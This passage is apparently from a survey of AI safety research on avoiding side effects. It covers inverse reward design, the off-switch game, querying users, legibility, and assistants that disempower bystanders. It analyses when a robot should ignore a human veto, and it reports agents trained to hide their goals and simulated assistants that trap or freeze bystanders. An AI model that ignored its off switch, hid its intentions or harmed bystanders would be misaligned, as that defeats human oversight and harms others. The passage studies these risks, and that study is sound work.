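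### Worst-case planning in Lavaland

Inverse reward design leaves the robot with a 10% belief in harm, and a robot that maximises expected reward would still cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined it with a worst-case planner. The robot samples rewards θ₁, θ₂ and so on from its belief, then looks for the route ξ that does best under whichever sampled reward is least favourable to it:

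ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i θ_i·φ(ξ)

A more cautious version takes the minimum over the sampled rewards separately at each step, so it can assume a different reward for each square. In a preliminary comparison, this version was much better at keeping the robot out of lava. The researchers suggest this is because it needs only one sampled reward that penalises lava, while the whole-route version needs a single sample that contains the worst case for every terrain.

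The "worst case" here is only the worst one sampled. In the shortcut example, a robot that drew ten samples would miss the possibility of harm about 35% of the time and would then cross. With fifty samples, this would happen about 0.5% of the time.

The planner also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which route has the highest worst-case reward, even though it never changes which has the highest expected reward. The researchers tried three reference points and found that the robot's average behaviour in the designer's environment worked best, although they expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

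"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid world with targets, grass, dirt and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The outcome measure was the proportion of runs in which the robot entered the lava.

In the simpler experiments, the robot's features directly identified the terrain of each square, including lava. In the harder ones, the robot saw only 50 numbers per square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a reward function to the numbers using 1,000 examples of those terrains. Because no example contained lava, the fitted function gave lava an arbitrary value, which could make it attractive to the robot.

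The robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava substantially better than one that took the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the lava-entry rates only as bar charts, with axes that run to 40% of runs for the direct features and 80% for the hidden ones. They describe the method as reliable when the features were direct. Every robot did worst when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. Lava had no label of its own, and the classifier had a good chance of labeling at least one lava square as a target.

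This is good evidence that the method prevents one kind of unforeseen damage in a small world. However, a robot that never moved would also have stayed out of the lava, and none of the unfamiliar terrain was worth visiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner also avoids good things it has not seen before, "like a giant pot of gold". They also assumed that the reward is linear in the features. If the robot saw each terrain as a mix of red, green and blue, probably no linear reward would come close to what Alice wants.

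A different planning rule can deal with the gold. Suppose the terrain is either lava, which makes the shortcut worth −8, or gold, which makes it worth 100. A worst-case planner detours, because the detour is worth 0, which is better than −8. A robot that minimises its largest possible regret crosses, because crossing risks a regret of 8 and detouring risks a regret of 100. In the original example, where harmless terrain is worth only 2, the same robot detours. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared the two rules for agents that learn a reward by asking questions. Minimising the largest regret did much better, but the paper measured success by regret, which favours that rule. The rule also ignores probabilities, so the robot would risk the lava even if gold were very unlikely.

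Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. Researchers have since turned reward design into a series of questions, each chosen to be as informative as possible. For example, a designer might be asked what weights to give a few features while the others stay fixed.

Hadfield-Menell describes another extension, in which people write a separate reward for each of several environments. The robot combines them by multiplying the evidence:

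P(θ | all the written rewards) ∝ P(θ) · P(w₁ | θ, M₁) · P(w₂ | θ, M₂) · …

Thirty people wrote a separate reward for each of five grid maps, and sixty did the same for environments where a simulated robot arm moved around a table, a vase and a person. In both studies, they finished sooner than when they wrote one reward for all the environments, and the robot's regret in new environments was lower. On the grid maps, they rated writing separate rewards 5.5 out of 7 for ease, compared with 2.4 for writing a single reward.

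In a further study with eighty people, participants took longer over maps where few rewards produced the right route, but sets of such maps led to lower regret. In all these studies, the researchers showed participants which route to aim for, so participants didn't have to work out their own preferences. The robot also planned with the average reward, so the studies don't test whether it would avoid terrain that people had forgotten.

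### Learning from what people have left alone

A robot's surroundings may hold evidence that its written reward lacks. Suppose the unknown terrain is a lawn with no footprints, and the robot knows that somebody has made one trip from one side to the other. The unmarked lawn is as informative as watching an owner carry a spare box around the vase, so with β = 1 it again raises the probability the robot gives to harm from 10% to 48%. With two such trips, it would rise to 89% instead. The detour is better on average when this probability is above 20%, so even a robot that maximises expected reward now goes around.

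Jeon and colleagues give a similar example with an untrodden carpet beside a paved path. They interpret the current state as a choice that people have made among all the states the place could be in. Shah and colleagues, who first proposed learning from the state in this way, instead add up all the histories that could have produced it:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ)

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot starts work, and the sum covers every sequence of human actions that ends in s₀. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, searches for the θ that best explains s₀, given a prior. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus λ times the written reward.

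In the basic vase room described earlier, the algorithm inferred a penalty for breaking vases, but it also inferred that the owner slightly liked standing on carpet, because most of the routes that fitted the evidence crossed carpet. When Shah and colleagues told the algorithm that the owner could have started anywhere, it considered many more routes and this false preference disappeared.

Knowing less about where the owner had started also made the robot safer around the distant vase described earlier. The robot had broken that vase because its owner had never had a reason to go near it. With the wider range of starting points, the owner might have started at the door the robot was heading for, and the shortest route to their goal would then have gone through the vase. The unbroken vase was now evidence that they cared about it, so the robot went around.

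The robot must also assume how long people have been acting there. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two actions could have served many goals. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that somebody took care, but it may underrate what people want done. In another test, the robot had no instructions, saw two apples in a basket near some trees, and correctly inferred that it should pick more. If it had assumed that the owner had spent 100 time steps collecting only those two, it would have concluded that the owner hardly cared about apples.

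Shah and colleagues question whether a robot should take on tasks that nobody gave it. They also note that people value some things they did not bring about. The atmosphere contains oxygen in spite of human activity, so a robot that attributes the state of the world to people's efforts would not infer that they want to breathe. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but possibly an important one for more capable systems.

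The original algorithm needs known physics and a world small enough to list every state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah et al., 2021) replaced the exact calculation with learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, this method could reproduce a skill from a single state sampled from an agent that had mastered it. This shows that the idea works beyond grid worlds, but reproducing a skill is different from working out what to leave alone.

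### When a robot should accept a veto

A human veto can prevent damage only if the robot allows it. A robot that is sure of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal while off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot that is unsure of its goal would leave the switch alone.

The robot moves first and can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. The plan is worth U to the human, who knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. Switching off is worth zero. This is a small CIRL game in which U corresponds to θ.

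A human who always chooses correctly allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the most the robot can expect if it decides alone. For the shortcut, with the detour as the alternative, the inequality is 1.8 ≥ 1.0. The difference of 0.8 is the expected loss from a 10% chance of losing eight points, which the veto removes. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, however confident it is that the plan is good.

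This result depends on the human choosing well. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows a plan worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether or not the terrain is harmful. Waiting is then worth

0.9 · (1 − ε) · 2 + 0.1 · ε · (−8) = 1.8 − 2.6ε

This is more than the 1.0 from crossing immediately only if the human's error rate ε is below 0.8/2.6, or about 31%. Above that rate, the robot does better by ignoring the human. If consulting the human also subtracts half a point, the limit falls to about 12%.

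In this example, a robot could have reason to ignore a human who catches every harmful crossing but is too cautious. It should stop waiting once they veto more than 44% of harmless crossings. If the human never vetoes a harmless crossing but misses some harmful ones, waiting is always at least as good as crossing immediately.

A more confident robot should tolerate fewer human mistakes. If it thinks the chance of harm is 1% rather than 10%, it should wait for the human only if they err less than about 4% of the time. If it is certain that crossing is harmless, it has no reason to wait for anyone who might be wrong. A later section covers robots that are confident but mistaken.

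People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with a noisily rational human, who allows a plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). With β = 1, waiting is worth about 1.59 in the shortcut example. With β = 0.2, it is worth about 0.94, so the robot should cross without waiting. For a belief in the shape of a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², they proved that

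Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow a plan as its value rises. The first term is the robot's gain from the human's choices depending on U. The second is the robot's expected loss if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. Waiting benefits the robot if it is uncertain enough and the human is discerning enough.

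A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the child cannot judge its driving, so the car should not let the child switch it off.

If designers made the robot as uncertain as possible about the reward, it couldn't tell which plans were worth proposing. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more plans to choose from.

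The basic game also has only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. The researchers note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later restated the problem as a standard game of incomplete information, in which the plan's value is first drawn at random and only the human learns it.

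### Choosing what to ask

The robot at the shortcut has only one thing to ask about, but a household robot could ask about every door, rug and box. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) worked out which questions are worth a person's time. Their agent divides the features of its surroundings into three groups: free features, which it may change; locked features, which it must not change; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise. A "safely optimal" policy is the best one that changes only free features.

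At the shortcut, this agent would detour until it had permission to cross. It therefore has a reason to ask even if the chance of harm is one in a thousand, whereas a robot that maximised expected reward would cross without asking. Zhang and colleagues limit the agent to one question about at most k features, rather than penalising it for taking up the user's attention.

The agent first rules out features that could never matter. In one example, it has to turn off a switch in an office. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving a box or opening a door. The agent begins by planning as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature, and its best plan crosses the carpet. It then plans again as if it had to leave the carpet clean, and its best plan moves a box and opens a door. It repeats this, forbidding changes to different combinations of features, until no new features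 appear in its plans. The carpet, two boxes and one door turn out to be relevant. The agent doesn't need to ask about a third box and another door, because its best plan would never change them, whatever the user said about the other features.

If k is too small to cover everything relevant, the agent picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better another question of the same size could have turned out. Suppose one shortcut saves two points and crosses one carpet, another saves three points and crosses two other carpets, and the agent can ask about two of the three carpets. If it asks about the pair on the longer shortcut, its maximum regret is two points, because the single carpet may be the only free one. With any other question, its maximum regret is three points, because both carpets in the pair may be free when the single one is locked, so the agent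 asks about the pair.

This rule guards against the worst outcome but does not always give the best average. If each carpet has a 50% chance of being free, asking about the pair gains 0.75 points on average, because both must be free, while asking about the single carpet and one of the others gains 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and was faster than that search as k grew. Its advantage over a simpler method that builds the question greedily was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the agent could ask about four. When they gave each carpet a probability of being free and measured average regret, their algorithm still did better than the greedy method, except when the probabilities were very high or very low.

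This agent changes only what it has permission to change, so choosing a poor question cannot make it less safe. That protection depends on the user answering correctly and on the agent having a feature for everything that matters. In the harder Lavaland experiments, the robot had no feature for lava, so an agent of this kind could not have asked about it.

The 2018 method assumes that the agent already has a safe policy to improve on. A follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), drops this assumption. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. If none exists, it can tell the user that the task can't be done safely.

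*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent that may push a box over a rug because its model of the world leaves out the damage. It proposes two complementary remedies. The agent can learn from a user's feedback, or people can change the environment, for example by moving the rug, which would protect it even if the agent never learned that it mattered.

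## Does making an agent's goal easy to infer reduce its side effects?

The methods described so far help a robot find out what a person wants. The second proposal from Amodei and colleagues, the reward autoencoder, instead helps an observer find out what the robot is trying to do. They credited the idea to Greg Wayne and suggested that it might limit side effects, because an action with many side effects may be harder to trace to a single goal. An agent that had to make its goal clear would tend to avoid such actions, even if nobody had penalised them.

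No published experiment appears to have tested whether the reward autoencoder reduces side effects. The evidence comes from worked examples and from experiments on related methods. Most of those experiments measured how well observers understood an agent rather than what it damaged.

### Reconstructing the objective

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an input into a code, the decoder estimates the input from the code, and training reduces the decoder's errors. In a reward autoencoder, the input is the agent's reward function and the code is its behaviour. The original proposal has no formula, so the one below is a reconstruction.

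At the start of each training episode, the program draws a goal g at random from a set of possible goals, each with its own reward function. The agent knows g, whereas the robot in CIRL has to learn θ. The agent follows a policy π, and a decoder q sees some or all of the resulting trajectory τ and assigns a probability to each goal. Training adjusts π and q together to maximise

E[R(τ; g) + λ · log₂ q(g | τ)]

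The first term is the reward for the task. The second is zero when the decoder is certain of the true goal. It is −λ when the decoder gives that goal a probability of 50%, which is a loss of one bit, so λ is the number of points deducted for each bit lost.

For any given policy, the best decoder reports the probabilities that follow from Bayes' rule. The average of log₂ q(g | τ) is then −H(g | τ), where H(g | τ) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains after seeing the trajectory. The mutual information between the goal and the trajectory is

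I(g; τ) = H(g) − H(g | τ)

H(g) is the uncertainty about the goal beforehand, which depends only on how the designer draws the goals. With the best decoder, the agent therefore maximises its task reward plus λ times the mutual information, up to a constant. A worse decoder underestimates the mutual information. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) describes the same approximation for skill discovery, where agents learn a range of distinguishable behaviours without being given a task.

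The proposal also doesn't specify how much of the robot's trip the decoder is given. If it is given the whole trip, the decoder can infer the goal from the box's final position whichever route the robot took, so the extra term does nothing to protect the vase. In the next two examples, the decoder is given only the first four steps.

### Two rooms with a vase

Suppose a robot has to take a box to either the left or right door of a room, with equal probability. The quickest route to either door takes six steps. It runs down the middle of the room, through a vase, and forks only at the end. The robot can also reach the left door along the left wall, or the right door along the right wall, in eight steps. It loses one point per step and none for breaking the vase.

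If the robot always goes down the middle, the decoder can only guess, and it loses one bit. If the robot always follows the wall on the side of its door, the decoder is always right. The extra term therefore discourages the shared route through the vase, as Amodei and colleagues suggested. However, the robot has a cheaper way to make its goal clear:

| Route to left door | Route to right door | Average steps | Bits lost | Score if λ = 3 | Trips that break the vase |
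|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Middle | 6 | 1 | −9 | All |
| Middle | Right wall | 7 | 0 | −7 | Half |
| Left wall | Right wall | 8 | 0 | −8 | None |

The best policy breaks the vase on the way to the left door and goes around it on the way to the right. The decoder learns that the middle route means "left", so the robot gains nothing by also using the left wall. This policy, or its mirror image, is best for every λ above 1, so raising λ further never produces a best policy that spares the vase on every trip.

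In a second room, the middle is clear and still takes six steps to either door. The only other route leads to the left door, takes seven steps and goes through the vase. Without the extra term, the robot always uses the middle and leaves the vase intact. With the term, it can reveal its goal by going through the vase whenever it is heading for the left door. This adds half a step per trip on average and removes the one bit of uncertainty about its goal. If λ is above 0.5, the robot therefore breaks the vase because of a term that was supposed to limit side effects.

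Transparency protects the vase if breaking it would suggest a goal that the robot doesn't have. Suppose the robot's goal is equally likely to be "carry the box across the room" or "carry the box across the room and break the vase". If a robot with the first goal takes the four-step route through the vase, it looks the same as a robot with the second. It can remove the doubt by taking the six-step detour. The detour is two steps longer, but the robot has the first goal only half the time, so this adds one step per trip on average. It is worthwhile if λ is above 1.

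So transparency and low impact coincide when the decoder learns more about the goal from the harmless option than from the harmful one, and this extra information outweighs the reward the agent gives up. This is most likely when causing the damage would make the agent appear to be pursuing another goal. A designer could arrange that by adding a vase-breaking goal to the set, but would first have to anticipate the risk to the vase. The agent would also have to practise breaking vases in training, even if only in simulation.

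The term does not measure harm. With two equally likely goals, the trajectory can provide at most one bit of information about the goal, so the term can change the average score by at most λ, whether the robot breaks a vase or cuts the power to a million homes. Empowerment penalties have the same weakness.

### Codes that only a decoder can read

The closest thing to a working reward autoencoder is VALOR, a skill-discovery method from *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018). VALOR gives the agent a random label at the start of each episode and trains a decoder to recover the label from the agent's trajectory. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes VALOR as an autoencoder in which the trajectory is the code. The labels don't represent rewards that anyone chose, but VALOR still trains the agent to act so that the decoder can recover them, as a reward autoencoder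 would.

VALOR's decoder receives only eleven observations, equally spaced along the trajectory, and none of the agent's actions. If it received the actions, the agent could signal the label through them and ignore its surroundings. This restriction forces the agent to "manipulate the environment to communicate with the decoder", which helps it learn interesting skills but works against avoiding side effects. For example, a broken vase would be an excellent signal because it stays broken in every later observation.

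Research on skill discovery suggests that making behaviours easy to tell apart is not enough to make them safe. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) warns that unconstrained skill discovery can produce unsafe behaviour. It therefore adds human preferences to the training and tests the result in simulated rooms with hazards. Hussonnois et al. (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, make a similar complaint about methods that reward an agent for covering distance.

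A trained decoder may also notice differences that people would miss. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) describes an agent that could signal which skill it was using by lifting part of its arm nine centimetres rather than ten, which would look the same to a person. To address this, the paper adds noise to the decoder's input so that the agent has to make its skills more distinct. That should make the skills easier for people to tell apart, but larger differences in behaviour may also change the surroundings more.

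### Agents that share or hide their goals

An agent can also learn to reveal its goal without any decoder. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, add a multiple of the mutual information directly to the reward. One version uses the information that each action gives about the goal, once the observer knows the current state:

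I(A; G | S) = E[KL(π_g(a | s) ‖ π₀(a | s))]

Here π_g is the agent's policy for goal g, and π₀ is its average policy over all goals. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The term is larger when the agent's policy for each goal differs more from its average policy. A positive weight on this term trains the agent to show its goal, and a negative weight trains it to hide the goal.

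The mutual information term in the formula also gives the agent no reason to avoid side effects. An agent should avoid breaking vases whatever its goal is, so careful behaviour should be much the same under every goal. Behaviour that doesn't depend on the goal adds nothing to the mutual information.

Strouse and colleagues tested their method on a five-by-five grid with a reward in either the top left or the top right corner. The first agent, Alice, knew which corner. When they trained her to share the goal, her first step was usually left or right, towards the correct corner. When they trained her to hide it, she went up as far as possible before turning, which took no longer. They then trained a second agent, Bob, who had to work out the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the reward when Alice was hiding its location than when she was sharing it.

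In a second game, Alice and Bob each needed a key to open the correct door, and Bob had the shorter path. If Alice picked up the key for one door, Bob could see where she was going and almost always got there first or at the same time. When Strouse and colleagues trained Alice to hide her goal, she learned in about half of the training runs to take a detour to fetch a master key that opened both doors. Bob beat or tied these goal-hiding Alices much less than half the time. Revealing its goal can therefore hurt an agent, and whoever it serves, if the observer is a competitor.

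Transparency is more useful between teammates. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, simulated pairs of agents that had to meet at each piece of food to collect it. Only the leader knew the collection order, so the follower had to infer it from the leader's movements. On each of seven grid sizes, they ran 250 simulations with an ordinary leader and 250 with a leader that had learned to make its goal clear. Teams with the clearer leader generally finished at least as quickly as the others. In *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each agent predicts what the others believe about its goal and acts to make that goal clearer.

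Strouse and colleagues measured how quickly agents finished their tasks. Faria and colleagues measured this too, along with how quickly the follower inferred the goal, but neither group measured damage. Artificial agents may also read signals that people cannot, so a team whose members understand each other perfectly could still be opaque to its owner.

### Robot motion that people can read

Robotics researchers have studied transparency to people for longer. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish legible motion from predictable motion. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. When a robot arm reaches for one of two neighbouring bottles, its motion is predictable if it moves straight towards its target.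 The motion is more legible if the arm swings out away from the other bottle.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics. They assume that people expect robots to move efficiently, so a goal is less plausible the more the robot has gone out of its way to reach it:

P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) · exp(−(cost so far + lowest cost from here to g − lowest cost from the start to g))

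A path's legibility score is the average probability that the observer assigns to the true goal along the way, with more weight near the start of the path.

In the first room with two doors, the middle route is efficient for both doors, so the observer gives each a probability of 50%. Suppose the robot instead takes four steps along the left wall, which makes its total route two steps longer than necessary if it is going to the left door and six steps longer if it is going to the right door. The observer then gives the left door a probability of about 98%.

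This observer has a fixed idea of how robots move, so the robot cannot teach them that the middle means "left". It has to use the wall on every trip to make its goal clear. If λ is slightly above 2, it does so and the vase survives. A model of a human observer therefore works better in this room than a trained decoder. The model doesn't help in the second room, where going through the vase is still the only way to show that the robot is heading for the left door.

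Dragan and Srinivasa tested their model on people recruited online. Participants watched slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot or a person reaching for one of two objects, and stopped the video once they thought they knew which. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, a statistically significant but small difference. Guessing at random times would have scored 2.5. In a second experiment with 297 usable responses, moderate exaggeration helped, but exaggerating beyond a certain point brought no further benefit. A follow-up with 90 people found that the most exaggerated path made them less confident about the goal and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

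In one of their simulations, the planner had to show that it was heading for the right-hand goal in a scene with an obstacle, and it moved the path much closer to the obstacle than an ordinary planner would. Legible motion avoids other objects the robot might be reaching for, because approaching them would mislead the observer. In one of Faria and colleagues' examples, an agent heading for a golden apple keeps as far as possible from the other apples. But legibility gives a robot no reason to avoid an obstacle that nobody would mistake for its goal, so a vase is safer around a legible robot if the robot might plausibly have come to fetch it.

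Legibility also tends to make plans less efficient. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) produced legible plans for a range of standard planning problems, but needed an extra term to keep the plans reasonably efficient. They also found that legibility could be improved much less in some problems than in others. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a way to adjust legibility smoothly, so far only in simulated reaching tasks.

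### Which goal should the robot show?

An agent that makes the wrong thing clear can leave other people worse off. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway while a robot came the other way. The robot signalled its destination, signalled the side on which it would pass, or used no legibility term. In a later analysis of the recordings, the researchers estimated how much of the work of avoiding a collision the robot had done. It did 14% with no legibility term, 9% when it signalled its destination, and 23% with the best method of signalling the passing side.

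Knowing the robot's destination was of little use to the pedestrians, since a robot coming down a hallway is obviously going to the other end. Some complained that the robot ignored where they were. It had made its goal clearer but left them to do more of the avoiding, which is a small negative externality. A second study compared two ways of signalling which side the robot would pass on against a version with no legibility term. Its 45 participants were listening to a recording and answering questions as they walked, and one of the two signalling methods still led to significantly smoother walking.

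Someone trying to protect a vase again needs to know the robot's route as well as its destination, so they must infer the goal from the robot's first few steps and then predict the rest of its path. Legible motion makes the goal easier to infer but can make the path harder to predict. In Dragan and Srinivasa's first experiment, people rated how well each path matched what they had expected on a seven-point scale, and predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher than legible ones. The exception was the two-armed robot, whose movements people expected to be less direct. With legible motion, an owner might therefore learn sooner which door the robot is heading for but still be surprised by its route.

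### Knowing the goal in time to object

An agent's goal can be easy to infer and still be bad. If a robot plays loud music at three in the morning, the neighbours can tell what it is doing, but the music still disturbs them. Transparency reduces harm only if an observer recognises the problem in time, can object, and can make the robot respond. In the earlier shortcut example, a free and always correct veto was worth 0.8 points per trip. If the person recognised the robot's plan in time on only half of the trips, the veto would be worth 0.4 points per trip.

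The observer also has to see the relevant part of the agent's behavior. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the observer can see only some squares of a grid. On one map, the agent visits a visible square several times before moving on, to strengthen the observer's belief about its goal. A reward for transparency gives such an agent a reason to signal its goal where people can see it, but doesn't give it a reason to be careful elsewhere.

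*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied people who could respond immediately. The user and the robot steer together, for example when someone with a motor impairment uses a joystick to control a robot arm. The robot infers which object the user wants and helps them reach it. It normally takes the shortest path, so when two objects are close together, the user cannot tell which one the robot has inferred. The legible version chooses movements that would be much more likely if the user wanted the inferred object than if they wanted any other.

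In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which object the robot had inferred. Participants were right in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance, and in 96% or 99% with legible assistance, depending on its strength. Some found the stronger version too assertive. In a test with 15 people and a real robot arm, the task took 12% longer with legible assistance, but participants used 27% less effort, presumably because they could tell sooner that the robot had understood them and let it carry on.

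This is the best evidence here that transparency helps people supervise a robot, but the researchers did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They warn that legible assistance could make such a mistake harder for the user to ignore. It should also make the mistake easier to spot, but the user may struggle to correct it. In their system, the user's share of control falls from 60% to as little as 20% as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the object. If the robot were confident about the wrong object, the user would therefore have the least control just before the robot reached it.

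## What happens to people the agent does not serve?

An agent that serves one person perfectly can still disregard everyone else's interests. In a CIRL game with one human, a neighbour's position is part of the world state, and the neighbour's movements are part of the transition probabilities T. The neighbour's welfare affects the reward only if the user cares about it. The self-driving car described earlier could therefore know its passenger's preferences perfectly and still soak a pedestrian.

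Many places where people want help from robots are full of bystanders. For example, a hospital robot that assists a nurse works among patients and other staff. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) calls this setting a single-principal multi-human assistance game. The agent acts for one user, but it should not take much control away from the other people present. Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots, has said that a patient won't use a device regularly unless it also makes the caregiver's life much easier.

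### Helping one person by trapping another

Yang and colleagues studied assistants that make no attempt to learn θ. These assistants try to increase the user's empowerment instead, on the theory that a person with more control over their surroundings can do more of whatever they want. (Amodei and colleagues had considered penalising the robot's own empowerment, which is a different use of the same measure.) A person's empowerment in state s is

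E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the person's next few actions, S′ is the state they lead to, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. If every action has a certain outcome, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can bring about. Someone who can reach any of eight squares has three bits of empowerment, and someone boxed into a single square has none.

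The assistant doesn't know how the user will choose, so Yang and colleagues drop the maximum, assume that the user moves at random, and estimate the mutual information from many simulated walks. They define an assistant as disempowering a bystander if the bystander's long-run empowerment is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

Suppose a user is trapped in a corner with zero bits of empowerment. The assistant can free them by pushing a box into a hallway or by stepping aside. Either option gives the user two bits, but pushing the box cuts a bystander from three bits to one, while stepping aside leaves the bystander at three. An assistant that counts only the user's empowerment scores both options the same, so it has no reason to spare the bystander. If the bystander sometimes gets in the user's way, the assistant even has a reason to prefer pushing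 the box.

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid to test how often this happens. It is a set of small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two humans follow fixed route-planning programs, and each earns a point for reaching a goal. They aren't competing, because their rewards are independent and they can stand on the same goal square together. The assistant learns by reinforcement learning over 1.25 million time steps and never observes either person's goal.

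The researchers examined four example grids in detail, each giving the assistant different abilities:

- When the assistant could push and pull neighbouring boxes, it pushed one into the hallway and left it there, shutting the bystander in. It never pulled the box back, though it could have, and stepping aside would have helped the user just as much.
- When it could only push, it helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much.
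- When it had no body and could move any box, it still disempowered the bystander.
- When it could also freeze the bystander for four time steps, it learned to do so, and used the ability more as training went on.

In each grid, the researchers tried empowerment and three simpler objectives that measured the user's options, such as the number of squares the user could reach. All four produced significant disempowerment in every grid. The freezing is the most informative result because the objective did not include the bystander. It probably happened because people in these grids cannot walk through each other, so a motionless bystander obstructs the user less.

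### How common is it?

In the first grid, Yang and colleagues made 110 variations by moving the key and the goals. The empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't block the way with the box. The two people's goals often differed between variations, which suggests that the narrow hallway was the cause, not a conflict over what they wanted.

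A 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, extends the test to randomly generated environments. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of these environments, depending on its objective and abilities. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, which makes sense because an extra ability can reduce harm or add to it. An assistant that can pull as well as push can clear a hallway it has blocked, while one that can freeze people has a new way to hurt them. Taking abilities away is also an unreliable safeguard, since in the push-only grid it mostly harmed the user.

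These percentages are not estimates for real homes or hospitals, because the program that generates the layouts starts the user in a spot with few exits and puts boxes next to them, so the assistant always has a user to free and boxes to move. The program also keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest route and discards any layout in which the bystander can't reach their goal. The bystander therefore starts with a clear path, which makes the harm easier to attribute to the assistant.

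The revision also includes a theorem about when such harm must follow. Call an action a local trade-off if, compared with an available alternative, it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η be how much more often the assistant picks such actions than the reference assistant does, added up over time. Let ε be the most that all its other differences from the reference assistant could give back to the bystander. Then

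bystander's loss ≥ η · δ_B − ε

and the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever η · δ_B is greater than ε. For example, if it makes three extra trade-offs that each take half a bit from the bystander, and its other behaviour gives back at most one bit, the bystander loses at least half a bit. Blocking a hallway is a special case, in which the action shrinks the set of places the bystander can reach.

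The proof is mostly routine and relies heavily on the assumption about ε. The theorem allows for an assistant that leaves the bystander better off, for example by blocking one hallway but opening three others. It also doesn't predict how often an assistant will face such trade-offs. It does explain why small harms need not cancel out, because an assistant that ignores bystanders has no reason to make up for the harm it does them.

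Some assistants leave bystanders better off. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied games in which several people negotiated trades, sometimes with the option of having an AI delegate negotiate for them. Players who never used the delegate did better on average than both players in games without AI and the people in their own games who used it, because the delegates proposed trades that created more value for both sides. Unlike the bystander in the hallway grid, who has no way to refuse the box, a trader can turn down a bad offer.

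### Counting everyone's empowerment

One fix is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the earlier example, pushing the box now scores 2 + 1 = 3 and stepping aside scores 2 + 3 = 5, so the assistant steps aside. This worked well, although Yang and colleagues had expected it to work only partly. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest.

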